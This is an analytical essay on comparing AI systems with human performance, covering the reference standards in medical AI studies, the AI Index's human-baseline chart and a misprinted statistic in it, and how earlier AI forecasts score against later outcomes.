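A medical comparison needs a reference standard, which is the diagnosis that counts as correct. Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford developed a system for identifying skin cancer using 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases, and compared it with dermatologists on fewer than 400 images. The standard was a good one because all of those diagnoses came from biopsies. The dermatologists looked at each image and decided whether to biopsy or treat the patient, or reassure them. The system did about as well as the dermatologists at distinguishing common skin cancers from a type of harmless growth, and melanomas from ordinary moles.

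A dermatologist in a clinic has to choose among far more than two diagnoses. They can also feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there and compare it with the patient's other moles. The test images provided none of this information, and they showed only lesions that somebody had already thought worth a biopsy.

Members of the Stanford group later noticed that their system was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, presumably because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin-lesion systems on a new set of images with a wider range of skin tones. All three did much worse than in their original tests, especially on dark skin.

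The prostate entry has a weaker reference standard. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope, and they often disagree. Google's researchers used the judgement of specialists in urological cancers as the correct answer for 331 slides. The system agreed with the specialists 70% of the time, compared with an average of 61% for 29 general pathologists. Two of the ten pathologists who graded every slide did better than the system. Because the specialists' judgement counts as correct, a test like this can't show that a system is better than they are.

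The slides also came from prostates that surgeons had already removed, whereas doctors usually choose a treatment earlier, using small needle biopsies. Google's researchers repeated the comparison on biopsies in 2020 and got a similar result (72% against 58%), so this milestone has held up better than the one for translation.

The diabetic retinopathy entry misdescribes its source, a study of about 25,000 retinal images from Thailand's national screening programme. The study compared an AI system with the programme's regular graders, but the AI Index team wrote that the system was more accurate than "specialists". An international panel of retina specialists supplied the reference standard. The system caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the graders. It correctly cleared 96% of the other images, compared with 98% for the graders.

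This was still impressive, and closer to practice than the other two comparisons because the images came from routine screening. But the researchers counted only images clear enough to grade. When Google tried the system in Thai clinics, the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. The patients then had to travel to a specialist elsewhere.

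### The chart that replaced the list

The AI Index now uses a line chart instead of a list. For each benchmark, the team divides each year's best system score by the human baseline, so 100% means equal to people and 105% means 5% higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* charts eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. Systems scored above the human baseline on ImageNet, the language test SuperGLUE and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They had reached or approached it on doctoral-level science questions, competition mathematics and questions that combine text and images.

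AI systems were still below the human baseline on two practical tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, the best system rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. On OSWorld, which tests whether a system can operate an ordinary computer, Stanford HAI reported a best score of 66.3%, or 92% of the human baseline of 72.35%.

The chart solves several of the timeline's problems. Readers can see when each line crosses 100% and how quickly it got there, and no editor has to decide what counts as "close". The chart also includes tasks at which AI is still worse than people. None of the eleven benchmarks is a game, but a near miss like Dota 2 would appear as a line below 100% if it were included.

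But the chart still depends on human baselines that come from very different groups, such as crowd workers for SuperGLUE and subject experts for the science questions. ImageNet remains on the chart with top-5 scoring, and the usual human baseline for that is Karpathy's. The team still chooses which benchmarks to include, and all of them are tasks that somebody could score.

Dividing by the baseline also makes the lines hard to compare. Karpathy's accuracy on ImageNet was 94.9%, so a perfect system would score only 105%, compared with 138% on OSWorld. A system that made half as many mistakes as Karpathy would score under 103%, so a small lead on the chart can mean far fewer mistakes.

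The 2026 report is much franker about faulty tests than the timeline was, but its most striking figure is wrong. It gives the share of invalid questions as 2% on a mathematics section of MMLU and up to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These numbers come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which used a statistical method to pick out the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and had experts check them. At best, 84% of the 50 questions, or 42, were invalid. The report's 42% appears to be this count mistaken for a percentage.

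The AI Index team seems to have printed these counts as percentages. Several of its other figures, such as 9%, 23% and 31%, are impossible as shares of 50 questions, because each question is worth 2%. Even the correct figure, 84%, would be a share of the questions that already looked suspicious, not of the whole test. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier review that found about 5% of GSM8K invalid. They also checked the first 100 questions and rejected about 30, nearly all because of faults in the automatic marking, which could mark "$7.00" wrong when the expected answer was "$7".

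## Using the timeline to judge earlier predictions

One entry in the timeline, on chess, includes both a prediction and its outcome. According to AI Index (2018), "some computer scientists in the 1950s" expected a computer to beat the human champion by 1967, but this didn't happen until Deep Blue's match in 1997.

The computer scientists were the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. Simon presented their joint speech at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and a journal published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" unless the rules barred it from competing (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist).

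Simon and Newell predicted that chess would take ten years, and it took thirty-nine and a half. The error is so large that the exact definition of success hardly matters. The prediction came true 28 years late, in 1996, if winning one game against the champion was enough, and 39 years late, in 2006, if the best humans had to have no real chance. The exception doesn't excuse the error either. Although chess federations have never let a program play for the human title, the best programs in 1967 were only starting to beat amateurs.

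Simon, however, called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was replying to William Rapaport, a computer scientist who had e-mailed him in 1998 to ask for the source of the chess prediction (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

He was also defending three other predictions: that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. The timeline has no entry for any of these.

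### Resolution criteria

A resolution criterion is the rule for deciding whether and when a prediction has come true. Suppose someone predicted in 2016 that AI would beat the best poker players by the end of 2018. The prediction was right if two-player poker counts, because Libratus won in January 2017, but wrong if the game must have more players, because Pluribus didn't win at six-player tables until 2019. A good criterion settles such questions in advance by specifying the task, the conditions, the human opponents, and whether to use the date of the event or of its publication.

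Earlier forecasters could not have known the timeline's entries, so a reader who wants to grade an old forecast has to find the entry that sounds most like it, and the two may not describe the same task.

A 2016 survey is a good test of how well that works. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. The survey had 352 respondents, about a fifth of those invited, and at least 24 answered each question. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

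Two later studies checked the answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated much of the survey in 2019 and also counted which of the 2016 tasks AI had achieved by the start of 2022. Levermore (2023) graded all 32 as of February 2023. Five of the tasks have a close counterpart in the timeline:

| Task as the survey worded it | Experts' median date | Timeline | Date under the survey's wording |
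|---|---|---|---|
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | Early 2025 | 2015 | 2020 (Zhang and colleagues); not by February 2023 (Levermore) |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | 2017 | 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy place as well as a typical person | Early 2024 | 2017 | By February 2023 (Levermore); disputed |
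| Translate most kinds of text in most popular languages as well as a bilingual amateur | Mid-2024 | 2018 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore) |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | Mid-2022 | 2019 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore) |

The median date is the date by which the experts, taken together, thought a task had a 50% chance of being feasible. If the timeline's dates are right, the experts were too cautious on all five tasks, by about six years on average. The timeline's Atari result came before the survey, in which the experts' median date for Atari was 2025. But the survey cited that result in its question, and it asked about all Atari games because DeepMind's 2015 system had done badly on some of them.

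Judged by the survey's own wording, the experts did much better. They were about five years too cautious on Atari, if Agent57 counts, and off by only about six months on poker. They were too optimistic on StarCraft. The translation forecast wasn't due until 2024, so "not yet" in early 2023 doesn't count against it.

### Disputes over the wording

Even detailed wording left room for argument. Zhang and colleagues accepted DeepMind's Agent57, which beat the human baseline on 57 Atari games, as meeting the milestone. But the Atari console has far more than 57 games, so a strict reader could say that nobody had tested AI on "all" of them.

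Counting Pluribus as meeting the poker milestone is also generous. Pluribus beat top professionals, but it never entered the World Series, and every player in its games started each hand with the same number of chips. In the main World Series event, players carry their chips from hand to hand and drop out when they run out, which calls for different tactics. Pluribus is still a much closer match than Libratus, which played two-player poker.

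Speech transcription was the hardest prediction to judge. The case for counting it as achieved rests on Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. In OpenAI's tests, Whisper came close to professional transcribers in English, and the survey asked only for the level of a typical person. But one reader of Levermore's analysis tried Whisper on a noisy recording with a mix of accents and thought it did worse than a typical person would. Another withdrew an objection after rereading the question. None of them would have accepted the timeline's 2017 entry, because it relies on Switchboard, which doesn't test transcription in noisy places.

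The StarCraft dispute was about the word "feasible". Zhang and colleagues noted that AlphaStar had beaten top players but not the very best. However, DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, to keep the contest fair. Someone could reasonably argue that without the limit it would have beaten anyone, so the task was feasible even though nobody had done it. Zhang's team avoided this problem in their 2019 survey by asking when each task would be "achieved and made public".

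### Three medians from one survey

The experts' median dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within specified numbers of years.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are where the average curve reaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues described each person's curve by two numbers, its shape and its scale, and drew one curve from the median of each. Levermore fitted no curves and used the middle answer from the first group of respondents.

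| Task | Average of curves | Curve from median parameters | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Early 2025 | Late 2033 | Mid-2026 |
| Poker | Early 2020 | Mid-2021 | Mid-2019 |

So the experts were five, six or nearly fourteen years too cautious about the result DeepMind announced for Agent57 in March 2020. On poker, they were either almost exactly right or two years too cautious.

The late 2033 date is hard to accept as a summary of what the experts thought. The first group's middle answer for when the chance would reach 50% was ten years, and the second group's middle estimate of the chance within ten years was 50%. Both point to 2026. Zhang and colleagues chose their method because earlier research had found that it made combined forecasts more accurate. But when the two medians come from different people, the resulting curve may not resemble anyone's answer.

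Asking again closer to the milestone made the forecasts only somewhat more accurate. In autumn 2019, about six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, Zhang's respondents gave a 50% chance that the Atari milestone would be reached by 2024.

### Scoring the whole survey

A few famous tasks are weak evidence of how accurate the experts were overall. Zhang and colleagues therefore used each task's forecast curve to find the chance that it would be achieved by 1 January 2022, and added up the chances. The total implied that the 2016 respondents expected 3.92 achievements, with a 95% range of one to seven. Zhang's team counted two, Atari and poker, which is fewer than expected but within the range that luck could explain.

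The timeline's dates would raise the count at the end of 2019 to five, adding translation, transcription and StarCraft to the other two. The same forecasts would then look slightly too cautious instead of slightly too optimistic.

The count of two is also a minimum. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that language models might already have been able to write the history essay or answer the factual questions in the survey, but nobody they knew of had run those exact tests. The experts expected Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, to be the first milestone reached, but AI still hadn't beaten the best players by 2022. Most entrants in the annual competition were university teams with little computing power, so the reason may have been that the task was hard or that the big labs weren't interested in it.

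Levermore used a Brier score, which measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to an event that happens scores 0.01 on that question, and one who gives it 10% scores 0.81. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

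Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, while the experts had expected about nine. The experts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been about 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times nearer. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

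A score of 0.21 is still not impressive. Someone who gave every task the same probability, equal to the share that were achieved (about 31%), would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in 2016. Levermore's method was also harsh on the experts, because he rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within five years and 50% within ten, he scored them as if they had given it 10% after five and a half years.

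The score depends heavily on a few disputed verdicts. Redoing the calculation with Levermore's published figures gives:

| Verdicts used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Levermore's own | 0.21 |
| Transcription not achieved | 0.19 |
| Atari achieved, as Zhang and colleagues judged | 0.24 |
| All five tasks achieved, as in the timeline | 0.26 |

Every row scores the same forecasts. The experts did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question when scored with the timeline's verdicts, but noticeably better than that when the transcription question is read strictly.

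### Forecasts with criteria set in advance

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, specified his predictions more carefully than most forecasters. In January 2017 he published a list of predictions with a probability for each and, for most, a description of what would count as success. A year later he graded himself in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). Of the eleven predictions he could grade, seven had come true and the other four were too optimistic.

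He gave his Brier score as 0.22, but his calculation has twelve terms because it includes a side prediction he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21.

The criteria worked well when they were specific. Brundage had predicted that one of the top three programs in an annual StarCraft competition would use deep learning. None of them did, though the fourth-place program did, so he marked the prediction wrong. He had also given a 70% chance to AI scoring over 120% of the human tester's score in Montezuma's Revenge. One run of one system had already done so in 2016, but researchers couldn't repeat it reliably, so he marked this prediction wrong too.

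His vaguer criteria were hard to judge. He had predicted something "really impressive" in transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to help with another. He could have asked ten experts whether this had happened, but he relied mainly on one, who advised him to count the prediction as a failure.

Checking a prediction against a score alone can miss important differences in how the score was achieved. Brundage correctly predicted that the best median Atari score would be between 400% and 500% of the human tester's. The top system scored 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best score among systems with resources comparable to the earlier ones was 223%.

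Two of his predictions show what would have happened if he had relied on the timeline. He gave a 60% chance that AI would do better than people on most recognised speech benchmarks by the end of 2017. He marked this false because the systems still couldn't handle noise, accents or several people talking at once. The timeline lists speech recognition as a 2017 milestone based on one benchmark.

The other prediction was a 50% chance that AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. That deadline hadn't passed when he wrote his review. AlphaStar beat Komincz in December 2018, days before the deadline, but the timeline's date of 2019 would put the win after it.

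### Predictions that a list of successes leaves out

Even with better dates, the timeline would list only successes. Readers could use it to learn that an earlier prediction came true early, on time or late, but not that it failed to come true at all.

This makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. In the 2016 survey, the experts' median dates were mid-2019 for Angry Birds and early 2022 for matching a shop worker at folding laundry. Levermore found that AI had achieved neither by February 2023, so both forecasts were too optimistic. Neither task has an entry in the timeline, so a comparison based on it would leave them out but include Atari and poker, where AI succeeded sooner than expected.

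A task may have been achieved even if it is missing from the timeline. Of the ten tasks that Levermore counted as achieved, only poker and transcription have a counterpart in the timeline. The other eight include writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions.

The list also ended in 2019, so it leaves out some of the experts' worst mistakes in the other direction, predictions that were too late. Their median date for matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, was 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its system had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the best student.

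The chess prediction has the opposite bias. People remember it because it was so wrong, and a collection of famous predictions will contain many like it. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser concluded that people often exaggerate the hype in the best-known early predictions. He also found that about 70% of the forecasts in a large collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one blogger, so the collection can't represent what experts in general believed.

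Choosing a source first and then grading everything in it is safer. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reported a test of this kind in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). The futurist Ray Kurzweil had made well over a hundred predictions about 2009 in a 1999 book. Volunteers graded all of them and found fewer than half true or mostly true. Kurzweil had put the figure at 86% when he graded himself.
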